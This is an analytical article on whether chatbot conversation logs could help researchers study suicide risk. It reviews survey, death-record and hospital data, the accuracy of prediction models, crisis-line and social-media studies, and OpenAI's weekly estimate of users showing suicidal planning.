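# Using chatbot conversations to study suicide risk: what the data could show and what stands in the way

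## How suicide is studied now, and what conversation logs might add

More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026), and no single cause explains these deaths. Researchers have studied them mainly through death certificates, surveys and hospital records.

People tell chatbots such as ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and some of them tell no one else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated how many of its users tell the chatbot about such thoughts each week. Chatbot companies store much of what users write. A conversation log is the stored text of an exchange between a user and a chatbot, with times and account details if the company keeps them. Whether researchers could learn anything new from these logs depends on what older sources already cover and where they fail.

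(Anyone in the United States who is having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, the national crisis line. Many other countries have lines of their own.)

### Thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths

Researchers distinguish between several kinds of suicidal thoughts and self-harm that people often group together in everyday speech. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of killing oneself. Planning or intent is ideation that includes a plan or a decision to act. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act carried out with at least some intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It can be hard to distinguish from an attempt in hospital records.

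Far more people think seriously about suicide than attempt it, and far more attempt it than die by it. In the United States in 2024, 14.3 million people reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 4.6 million reported making a plan and 2.2 million reported an attempt, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*. *Mortality in the United States*, by Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a final count of 48,824 suicide deaths that year. For each death, about 45 people reported an attempt and about 290 reported serious thoughts. Worldwide, WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives only an indication that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide.

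The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) puts the 2024 suicide rate at 14.4 per 100,000 people (23.2 for males and 5.7 for females). *Suicide Deaths*, from the health-policy research organization KFF, gives 13.7 for the same year. The figures differ because KFF's is age-adjusted, meaning recalculated for a standard mix of ages so that years with older and younger populations can be compared fairly.

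Suicidal ideation and attempts can also change separately. Kime (2026), in *Suicidal ideations rise among veterans, but attempts remain stable, study finds*, reported from a survey of 2,636 people that ideation among American veterans rose by nearly 50% in five years while attempts stayed level. A rise in suicidal talk, in chatbot logs or elsewhere, is therefore weak evidence of a rise in attempts.

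### What the existing records hold

Death certificates provide the closest thing to a complete count of suicides, but the data arrive late. Final US figures usually appear 11 months after the year ends, because officials need time to investigate some causes of death. Provisional figures appear sooner, but later revisions can reverse the apparent trend. Using certificates received by May 10, 2026, Ahmad and colleagues counted 48,789 suicides in 2025, 35 fewer than the year before. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reported an increase of nearly 250. Detailed analysis takes longer still. *Suicide Rates Largely Unchanged in 2023, but Still High* (Tsai, 2025), the CDC's account of the 2023 rates, came out in September 2025. World figures take the longest. WHO's estimate of 727,000 suicides in 2021, a rate of 8.9 per 100,000, was published in 2025, according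 to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025).

Death records also lack detail. A certificate gives the person's age, sex, race, place and cause of death, but nothing about the weeks before. The national rate changes little from year to year, staying between 13.5 and 14.2 per 100,000 from 2018 to 2023, according to the CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*. The cause on the certificate can also be wrong. *Late-life suicide*, an analysis of a large European survey of older people, could not rule out that some deaths recorded as accidents were suicides.

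Surveys are the main source on suicidal thoughts because they reach living people. The American figures above come from a yearly federal survey, the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Its future looked doubtful after the government laid off the entire 17-member team responsible for it, but the 2025 results were still published. *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (Shastri, 2026) reported that serious thoughts of suicide, suicide plans and attempts had declined among adolescents since 2021, and that trends among young adults were similarly favorable.

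Survey findings depend heavily on wording. In Korea, 9.9% of older respondents said they had thought about wanting to die in the past year, but *Associations Between Mental-Health Factors, Quality of Life, and Suicidal Ideation* notes that the question may also pick up passive wishes for death. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* tested the problem by asking 1,570 participants one yes-or-no question about whether they had ever seriously thought of killing themselves, then having them choose the most severe thought they had ever had from a graded list. Of those who had said yes, 8.8% chose nothing beyond passive thoughts. Of those who had said no, about 14% chose an active thought of killing themselves. Nearly four in five participants had said yes, so this was far from a general sample and the percentages will not carry over, but a single question probably misclassifies people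 in both directions elsewhere too. Other people skip the question. In the European survey, ideation answers were missing, refused or "don't know" for more than half the sample.

Hospital records include dates and don't depend on survey answers, but they cover only people who reached a hospital, and their diagnostic codes can group suicide attempts with other injuries. In one American study of 5,167 patients with recorded self-injury, 37% had made no suicide attempt, and their injuries were accidental, non-suicidal or of unclear intent.

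The three sources show different trends. *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reported that the share of US emergency visits that were for suspected attempts fell over that period. The number of people who reported an attempt in the federal survey rose by 454,000 between 2021 and 2024. Deaths peaked in 2022 and then dipped. These trends don't strictly contradict each other, since a share of all visits can fall just because people come in more often for other reasons. But nobody can tell from these series how many people were in crisis in a given month.

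### Scoring a prediction

Much suicide research aims to predict who will attempt or die by suicide. The arithmetic of these predictions will also apply to any classifier run on chatbot conversations. A classifier is a program, often a language model, that labels a message, conversation or user as showing suicide risk or not. As an invented example, suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 people, 100 of whom attempt suicide within a year.

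| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 80 of 575, or 14%. About six of every seven people flagged are therefore false positives, even though the classifier's sensitivity and specificity seem high.

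Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of a defined group that has a condition during a stated period. If the same classifier screens 10,000 people, of whom only 10 will attempt suicide, it flags 8 of those 10 and about 500 others, so its positive predictive value drops below 2%.

### Fifty years of weak prediction

The best-known result in this field is that risk factors predict later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. It comes from *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), which pooled 365 studies that had followed people over time, with 3,428 separate estimates of how well a factor predicted one of these outcomes. Prediction had not improved in 50 years. In a plain-language account of the work, Franklin and Ribeiro wrote that guessing would be right about 50% of the time and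 that no known risk factor did much better than 60%.

*Suicide risk assessment* fairly objects that no therapist judges a patient by one or two factors alone. Franklin and colleagues had themselves noted that the studies rarely combined factors, and that nearly 80% of the tests came from the same five broad categories. The average study also ran for nearly ten years. Their results therefore show that single, familiar factors are poor predictors of suicide risk in the distant future, but leave open how well many factors together, measured close to the event, might predict it.

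Suicidal ideation is itself one of these modest factors. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide. Its positive predictive value was 1.7% over an average of nine years, and only 0.3% outside psychiatric care. Suicide plans were associated with about 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with about 3.2 times for unspecified ideation, though only four of the studies covered plans. Results varied greatly between studies, so the pooled numbers are rough.

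Franklin and Ribeiro placed their hopes in machine learning, which can weigh hundreds of factors at once, and cited a study by their own group with about 90% accuracy. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has since reviewed 53 such studies, including that one. In the cited study's sample, 63% of the patients had made an attempt, and a proportion that high raises the positive predictive value. With the sensitivity and specificity that Spittal and colleagues extracted from the study, the same algorithm would have a positive predictive value under 5% in a group where 2% make an attempt.

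Across the studies that followed a whole group over time, algorithms for predicting suicide had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, so they missed more than half of the people who died. Spittal and colleagues calculate that an algorithm this accurate would be correct for roughly 0.1% of the people it flagged in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. The figure would be 17% among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias.

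Such tools are often scored by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The algorithms predicting suicide scored 0.69, while McHugh and colleagues found 0.68 for expressed ideation alone. The populations and follow-up times differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the algorithms did little better than expressed ideation.

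Results for young people look better. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reported a score of 0.84 for predicting attempts. Study design may explain some of the improvement. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, algorithms for predicting self-harm scored 0.93 when researchers had selected cases and controls, and 0.80 when they had followed a whole group. Nearly all of this work used health records, insurance claims and registers, so it doesn't show what a person's own conversations would add. The difficulty of predicting rare events also applies to conversations.

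### Thoughts that people keep to themselves

Expressed suicidal ideation has low sensitivity as a predictor of suicide, meaning that many people who died by suicide had expressed none when assessed. McHugh and colleagues put the share at about 60% overall and nearly 80% outside psychiatric care. The assessment often took place years before the death, so these people may have developed suicidal thoughts later rather than concealed them.

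Better evidence of concealment comes from people's last days and from people who admit to it afterwards. *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Freedenthal, 2025) reports that two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before their death. Freedenthal recalculated that figure from a research review that had arrived at 50% without weighting its studies by size. Both figures cover only people who had been asked, so they probably overrepresent patients already in care. The paper also cites an Australian study in which 39% of adolescents and young adults with suicidal thoughts had not told their therapist, and an American one in which 48% of adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or physician.

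Freedenthal, a social worker who once hid suicidal thoughts, lists reasons people keep them secret. Some want to spare their family blame, and some expect to be judged. Others fear that whoever they tell will call the police and that a hospital will hold them against their will. Some don't want anyone to stop them. Most of these fears arise with a relative or a clinician because that person might react.

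### Why thoughts arise, and why some people act

The interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005, is among the most influential accounts of how suicide comes about. In this theory, people come to want to die when they feel that they belong with no one and are a burden to others, and see no prospect of either changing. Joiner argued that a serious attempt also requires "acquired capability", meaning that the person has lost some of their fear of death and gained tolerance for pain, usually through repeated painful or frightening experiences.

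Later theorists focused on that gap between wanting and acting. The psychologists David Klonsky and Alexis May named this approach the ideation-to-action framework. It has one explanation for how suicidal thoughts develop and another for how some people move from thoughts to an attempt. Depression and hopelessness distinguish people who have suicidal thoughts from people who don't fairly well, but they are much less useful for distinguishing people who have made an attempt from people who have only thought about it. The timing also differs. First thoughts often come years before an attempt, while the move from thought to action often happens within days or hours, as *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes.

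Franklin and Ribeiro think their results count against all existing theories. They argue that a factor's causal effect on a later outcome can never be stronger than the overall link between the two. Since every factor in the theories predicts weakly, they conclude that each is at best a weak cause, one part of a large and varying combination. Their conclusion about complexity is easy to accept, but their argument against the theories is less secure because it assumes that researchers measured the factors when they mattered. If a sense of being a burden peaks for two days and then passes, a questionnaire from eight years earlier will miss it, even if it was a strong cause.

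### What logs might add

The most obvious gap that logs could fill is day-to-day timing. Someone who writes to a chatbot on four nights in one week leaves four dated entries, whereas a yearly survey would have one answer for the whole year. McHugh and colleagues left open whether measures taken closer to the event would be more strongly associated with suicide, and logs are one of the few sources researchers could use to check this without recruiting people in advance. But the entries come only when the person chooses to write, so a ten-day gap might mean that they recovered, changed phones or were at their worst.

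Logs might also hold disclosures that the person made to no one else. A chatbot doesn't look upset and, as far as many users know, won't alert anyone. If even a modest share of the people who deny suicidal thoughts to a doctor tell a chatbot about them, logs would cover a group that clinical records systematically mark as not suicidal. Researchers can't tell from a log alone whether the user told anyone else, so they need the user's own statement or another record to compare.

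Chatbot logs also record people's own words. Survey designers decide in advance which thoughts count as serious and which circumstances to ask about, and bereaved relatives can tell interviewers only what they saw or now remember. In a log, a person can mention wanting to disappear, owing rent and feeling like a burden in the same message, in the order these came to mind. Researchers could check whether the feelings in Joiner's theory appear before intent does. They would have to allow for users who are writing fiction, asking about a friend or joking.

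Finally, a log includes the chatbot's replies, while a diary contains only the person's own words and a clinician's notes are one side's summary. Researchers can see whether the chatbot suggested a crisis line or a trusted person, whether it ignored the remark or made things worse, and what the user wrote next. It is harder to tell what effect the reply had. Chatbots answer differently when a message sounds more desperate, so the users who get the most urgent replies will tend to be those who were already worst off. Simply comparing users by the replies they received could therefore make a helpful reply look harmful.

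## What crisis-line chats, web searches and social media posts have taught researchers

For more than a decade, researchers have studied three kinds of digital text in which people mention suicide: crisis-line chats, web searches and social media posts. Like chatbot logs, which are a newer source, these texts are dated, in people's own words and mostly written without a researcher asking. The results so far are the best available evidence of what chatbot conversations could show about suicide risk.

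### Crisis lines

Crisis-line chats are the most similar to chatbot conversations, because a person in distress types to someone who types back. One of the bigger collections comes from 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. In *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026) analyzed 71,148 of its chats from July 2017 to June 2021. They looked for cognitive distortions, the rigid and unrealistically negative habits of thought that cognitive behavioral therapy tries to change. Their program searched every message for 265 Dutch phrases and patterns that experts in this therapy link to such thinking. The word "never", for instance, counts as a sign of all-or-nothing thinking. At least one phrase appeared in 22% of help seekers' messages and 14% of counselors' messages. Help seekers used phrases linked to "personalizing",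 the habit of taking the blame for things, 20 times as often as counselors did.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the personalizing phrases include the Dutch for "because I" and "because my", which a counselor on shift has little reason to write. Ten Thij and colleagues cite earlier research in which pronouns did not explain why people with depression used more of these phrases. But that research compared people with depression to a random sample, and presumably both groups were writing about their own lives.

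The study also makes a fairer comparison, with ordinary Dutch writing. The phrases appeared in 23% of messages in an average help seeker's chat, compared with 19% of tweets by an average Dutch Twitter user and 21% of sentences from Dutch websites. ten Thij and colleagues report a standardized difference (the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups) of 0.031 between help seekers and Twitter users. Recalculating it from their averages and spreads gives about 0.3, which is still small.

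The monthly share of messages containing one of the phrases also stayed near 22% for almost four years, including during the pandemic. Either people's thinking was equally distorted throughout, or the phrase count barely changes with how bad things are. It's not possible to tell which from the data, because the helpline's intake questionnaire didn't separate mildly from severely suicidal people well enough to provide a comparison group, and the service is anonymous, so the study has no record of what help seekers did later.

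Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has given researchers even larger archives. It has also drawn criticism for sharing data with a company called Loris.ai. Even with archives of this size, researchers still have trouble finding out how conversations turned out. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), an early study of a text service of this kind, started with 80,885 conversations but could use only 15,555 for its main analyses, because the other texters had not answered a survey on whether they felt better. People who felt worse may well have been less likely to answer.

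*Hanging in the Balance* (2025) uses whether the texter left partway through, an outcome available for every Crisis Text Line conversation, instead of relying on the survey. The study searched 1,000 conversations, half of which had ended with the texter leaving, for pivotal moments, where the likely outcome depends heavily on what comes next. But texters also leave for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as a parent walking in or the phone dying.

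Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, studied calls to emergency services, an outcome closer to suicide itself. They trained a classifier to distinguish Crisis Text Line conversations in which the service had called for an emergency intervention from those in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. Mentions of the means of suicide were the strongest predictor and contributed about 28 times as much as expressions of hopelessness. The classifier did nearly as well with three-quarters of the conversation as with all of it. It is hard to judge how much better than chance it did, because the paper gives the share of emergency cases as 9% in one place and 22% in another.

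The task was also easier than the one counselors face, because it left out texters at intermediate risk, such as those who had a plan but no immediate intention of carrying it out. And the label depends on the same things the classifier detected. Crisis Text Line's counselors ask about thoughts, plans, means and timing, in that order, and involve a supervisor if the answers are alarming, so a classifier that picks up mentions of means is largely detecting the results of this procedure.

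*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) compared 312 chats that the Israeli hotline Sahar had escalated to the police or child protection with 2,997 others in which people had expressed suicidal ideation. The model caught about half of the escalated chats, with an area under the curve of 0.69. Talk of a specific plan and intent was the strongest predictor, but the researchers note that hotline procedure may inflate its strength, since such talk usually prompts escalation.

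The weaker predictors may be more informative. Chats in which people described feeling like a burden, or being depressed, were slightly less likely to be escalated. This is compatible with Joiner's interpersonal theory, in which feeling like a burden contributes to the wish to die but not to the capability to act on it. A more mundane possible explanation is that people in immediate danger spend the chat talking about the danger.

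Few hotline studies have checked what callers went on to do. One exception is *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used calls of about an hour each from 1,284 people to a Beijing hotline. Staff phoned callers back on a schedule over 12 months to ask whether they had attempted suicide. A language model summarized each transcript and predicted the outcome from the summary. Combined with the hotline's own risk scale, it reached an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 76%, compared with about 49% for the scale alone. This would be a large improvement if it held up, but the test set had only 46 people, so classifying a couple of callers differently would move the score by several points.

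### Web searches

People also type things into a search engine that they might not tell a counselor. Researchers have rarely obtained individual search histories, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* notes, and the studies that use them tend to be small.

In *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders*, Moon, Van Meter and colleagues (2021) studied Google search histories shared by 43 patients aged 15 to 30 who had been hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or behavior. The researchers read 37,738 queries from the three months before each admission. Twenty-seven patients had made suicide-related searches, and 33 had searched for help, including for clinics, therapists and the rules of a psychiatric ward. Only three had looked for a crisis line.

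So 16 people reached hospital without a suicide-related search that the researchers could recognize. Four patients made all their suicide-related searches in the week before admission, while 14 made all of theirs at least four weeks before, so an alarm triggered by a burst of searches in the final week would have missed the larger group. The lack of a comparison group matters because many people who search for suicide after a news story or a television series are in no danger. The researchers had also read each patient's clinical record first, which helped them interpret ambiguous queries but meant they knew what to look for.

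Researchers who lack a comparison group can compare people with themselves. Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, recruited 62 people who had attempted suicide, but only 26 supplied search data. Of the rest, 15 were unwilling, 17 had technical problems and four had no Google account. The histories covered 30 attempts with reasonably certain dates. For each attempt, the researchers compared the person's searches in the preceding 7, 15, 30 and 60 days with their usual pattern.

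The most common change, in search habits such as how often or at what hour the person searched, preceded 9 of the 30 attempts. Unusual levels of searching related to suicide methods and unusual levels of anger preceded seven each. Some of these changes probably arose by chance, because the researchers tested ten warning signs as well as search habits, over four time windows. Some of the attempt dates could also be off by up to two weeks, which makes any conclusion about the final seven days less certain. Even the most common change was absent before 21 of the 30 attempts, although the researchers already knew who had made an attempt and roughly when.

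Most search research uses totals for a whole population instead. If searches about suicide rose before deaths did, health officials could detect the rise in deaths long before the death certificates came in. *How Search Engine Data Enhance the Understanding of Determinants of Suicide*, a study of India, describes a mixed record. In Japan, searches rose before the suicide rate did, but researchers who repeated the method in Taiwan and Australia got contradictory results. In the United States, the people who search for practical information about suicide correspond to the population that attempts suicide, but not to the population that dies by it. A search index could therefore follow attempts fairly well but mislead anyone using it to track deaths.

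A search index can also work for years and then fail. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the volume of certain searches to estimate flu levels before the CDC published its reports from doctors. Its estimates closely matched past seasons, but it missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. At the height of the 2012–13 season, its estimates were about double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

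David Lazer and colleagues, who examined the failure in the journal *Science* in 2014, gave two main reasons. Google had chosen its search terms from tens of millions of candidates because they had risen and fallen with flu in the past, but some of them merely followed the winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed even when the number of ill people stayed the same. Suicide would be harder to track than flu because final suicide counts take most of a year, whereas flu forecasters can check themselves against new figures every week. An index that had become inaccurate could therefore mislead officials for months before anyone noticed.

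### Social media

Much of the research on social media uses r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts ask strangers for support. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, collected 59,607 posts from May 2023 to February 2024 and looked for the three factors in Joiner's theory: not belonging, feeling like a burden, and acquired capability. They started with key phrases from earlier writing on the theory. A program converted the posts and phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then labeled the posts whose numbers were close enough to those of the phrases. The researchers drew new phrases from the labeled posts, had psychologists on the team vet them, and repeated the process until the set of phrases stopped changing.

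The program labeled about 14% of posts for not belonging, 6% for feeling like a burden and 3% for acquired capability. Shimgekar and colleagues call the 1,508 posts with all three labels "lethally suicidal". Their psychologists agreed with the program's labels around 90% of the time.

The three labels overlap so much that they may partly measure one thing, such as how explicitly a post talks about suicide. In the theory, capability is separate from the wish to die, but 1,508 of the 1,980 posts with the capability label (about three in four) also had both of the other labels, which are uncommon in the forum as a whole. The finding that high-risk posts often mention planning and attempts is nearly circular, because the definition of capability included phrases about suicidal behavior and intent.

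The study also couldn't include posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed. Moderators may remove posts that express immediate intent, so the most urgent ones could be missing. No one checked what happened to the people who posted, so "lethally suicidal" is a prediction from the theory rather than an observed outcome.

Facebook had far more data and could act on it. In 2017 the company began scanning posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk without waiting for another user to report them. Trained staff reviewed what the system flagged and could show the user sources of support or, if the danger looked immediate, contact emergency services. Facebook extended the system to much of the world, but not to the European Union. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year.

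Facebook published a fair amount about how the system worked. Its engineers explained that they had trained it on posts that users had reported, and that worried comments from friends, such as asking whether the person was OK, were a useful signal. But the company didn't publish the system's sensitivity or positive predictive value, how many of the 3,500 people were in danger when help arrived, or whether they did better afterwards than similar people the system had missed. The number of people reached can't substitute for these measures, because a system that flagged enough users at random would also reach many people.

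### Why substitute labels are weak

Almost every study above uses a substitute for the outcome that matters. A high score means only that the classifier reproduces the labels its makers gave it well.

The easiest label to obtain is the forum where somebody posted. In a second experiment, on Reddit, Low and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which of 11 forums, most of them about mental health, a post came from, and it scored 0.91 on average. People in a suicide forum write about suicide, and recognizing the subject of a post is far easier than predicting what its author will do, the task for which Spittal and colleagues found that algorithms scored 0.69. Many people who post in a suicide forum will never attempt suicide. A study that treats users of other forums as non-cases will also count as safe some people who do attempt it but never posted in the suicide forum.

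Having someone judge the risk from the text is an improvement, but that person still sees only the text. On the Sahar hotline, psychologists reviewed 600 chats and mostly agreed with the volunteers' labels (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the two groups judge risk similarly, but both could still be wrong.

In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, a classifier that detected expressed suicidal ideation perfectly would have missed about six in ten of the people who died, because they had expressed none when assessed. Its developers could still truthfully report 100% accuracy against their labels.

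Helplines offer a somewhat better label because, as *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) points out, a trained operator assigns it during the call, rather than someone coding the text later. The operator can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. But operators also act on their judgments, which makes those judgments harder to check later. If the police reach a caller in time and no attempt follows, the operator's correct warning would count as a false positive in a study of later attempts.

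The Beijing hotline's follow-up calls come closest to measuring the real outcome. Staff asked the caller or, if they couldn't reach the caller, whichever relative answered the phone. But a relative may not know about an attempt, and either the caller or the relative may not want to disclose one.

### How chatbot conversations differ

Someone alone with a chatbot has more privacy, and may be franker, than someone posting on Reddit for strangers to read or writing to a helpline counselor. But people who contact a helpline have already decided that they need one, while most chatbot users are asking about something else. Emergency cases made up 9% of the Crisis Text Line test set, even after Low and colleagues had restricted it to suicidal texters. The share would be far lower in ordinary chatbot use, so the same classifier would have a lower positive predictive value.

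Chatbot conversations can also be much longer. Half of the r/SuicideWatch posts had 94 words or fewer, and the 113 chats between help seekers and counselors averaged about 89 messages. A chatbot user might write for months under one account, including long stretches when nothing is wrong. Researchers could then compare each person's messages with their earlier ones, as Areán and colleagues did with web searches, but using whole sentences instead of a few search terms.

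About one in five posts on r/SuicideWatch got no comments, whereas a chatbot answers nearly every message, and its answer affects what the user writes next. Crisis Text Line's counselors also influence what texters write, but they work through a set list of questions, so if no plan comes up in a risk assessment, the texter has probably denied having one. A chatbot might never have asked about a plan, or might have given a hotline number and moved on, so researchers could infer very little from the user's silence about one.

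Companies also update their chatbots often, which could cause the same problem that undid Google Flu Trends. If a new version asked more questions about suicidal thoughts, the number of conversations that mention a suicide plan could jump the week it was released, even if the number of users with a plan hadn't changed.

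## Counting suicidal conversations: company figures and public collections

The most widely quoted figures on suicidal conversations with a chatbot come from OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), a company post, estimates that about 0.15% of each week's active users have at least one conversation with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

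ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, the number given in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ABC7 News' headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, is based on the same estimate but describes it loosely. People also talk about suicide when they are grieving, writing an essay or wishing to be dead without any plan. Including them would give a larger number, which OpenAI's post doesn't report.

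### Two estimates, two definitions

OpenAI's first percentage is the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The second is the share of messages that contain explicit or implicit signs, including signs of ideation without a plan. The second percentage is smaller despite its broader definition because most messages, even from many users in crisis, are about something else.

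OpenAI's percentages for messages and users cannot be combined to work out how much a suicidal user writes, because they count different groups of people. If 1,000 users each sent 50 messages in a week, 25 of the 50,000 messages and one or two of the users would qualify, which suggests around 17 messages each. But some of the 25 messages would come from people who expressed a passive wish to be dead, and the user figure excludes those people.

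The post doesn't report the share of users who express suicidal thoughts without a plan, which would be more useful to compare with surveys. In the 2024 American survey, about three times as many people reported serious thoughts of suicide as reported making a plan. If ChatGPT's users are at all similar, the share who express suicidal thoughts in a week is well above 0.15%. But some people with a plan may be more inclined to write about it than people with passing thoughts, so the survey ratio is a poor guide to how much higher the share is.

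OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis. It said that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure, and that small differences in method can therefore change the result significantly. It expects the estimates to change as it refines its definitions and as users' behavior changes, and it warns that later measurements may not be comparable. The three categories also overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people twice. A user counted for suicidal planning may also be among the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or the 0.15% with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

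### From a week to a year

National surveys usually ask about the past year, and converting a weekly percentage to a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week. The yearly share is then 0.15% if the same people make up the weekly 0.15% each time, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they are different people every week. In between, it is 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which each counted person appears.

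The 4.6 million Americans who reported making a suicide plan in 2024 were a little under 2% of the country's adults. ChatGPT's yearly share would be about the same if the average person appeared in four separate weeks, 3.9% if they appeared in two, and 0.4% if they appeared in 20. So ChatGPT users could be much more or much less likely than American adults to plan suicide, and either would be consistent with OpenAI's estimate. People also start and stop using ChatGPT during the year, and many of them live outside the United States, which makes the comparison harder.

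*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has a similar problem when it uses the 0.15% to estimate the monthly number of such conversations. It notes that one user may have several, and that the estimate may count a conversation more than once if it continues past the end of a week. OpenAI could answer the question about people directly by counting the distinct accounts its system flagged over 12 months. That would still count someone with two flagged accounts twice, but the uncertainty would be far smaller than the present 52-fold range.

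### Little to compare it with

OpenAI's later posts on mental health have not updated the 0.15% figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Applying 0.15% to 900 million gives about 1.35 million people, but this assumes that neither the users nor the chatbot had changed in a way that would affect the percentage. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. A Reuters story on the report, carried by Geo News as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), says that fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for over three hours straight, but it mentions no count of suicidal conversations.

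A new figure from OpenAI might not reveal a trend. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that warning signs can be spread over several conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. OpenAI now uses a model to write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can take into account in a later conversation. If the company used these summaries in its next count, it would probably find people the first count had missed, and the percentage could rise even if the number of users at risk had not.

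Other developers have published little that helps estimate the number of suicidal conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its suicide and self-harm classifier but did not say how often the classifier flags a conversation. The counts Anthropic has published concern broader kinds of use and do not show how many users were suicidal. It reported in 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, and in 2026 it searched about 639,000 conversations for requests for personal guidance.

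### Why rare events are hard to count

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false positives when the behavior it detects is this uncommon. Suppose that 0.15% of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, really express planning or intent in a given week, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80%. It would flag 960,000 of them and miss 240,000. Its specificity determines how many of the other 798.8 million users it would also flag.

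| Specificity | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 960,000 | 7,988,000 | 11% |
| 99.9% | 960,000 | 798,800 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 960,000 | 79,880 | 92% |

With 99% specificity, which would be excellent for most medical questionnaires, the classifier flags nearly nine million people, and about eight in nine of them are false positives. Treating the share of users flagged as the rate would give 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate.

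Counting users also requires a more accurate classifier than counting messages does. If the system checks each message separately and counts a user after a single flag, every message is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000. If its mistakes were independent of each other, someone who sent 50 ordinary messages in a week would have about a 0.5% chance of being counted as suicidal, which is more than three times OpenAI's entire estimate. The true effect would be smaller because real mistakes cluster in the same users, such as a crime novelist whose messages are wrongly flagged again and again. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from messages and conversations to a count of users.

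The company describes the tradeoff between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) in a footnote to its October 2025 post, and says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. But the post doesn't give the sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value of the system that produced the 0.15% figure.

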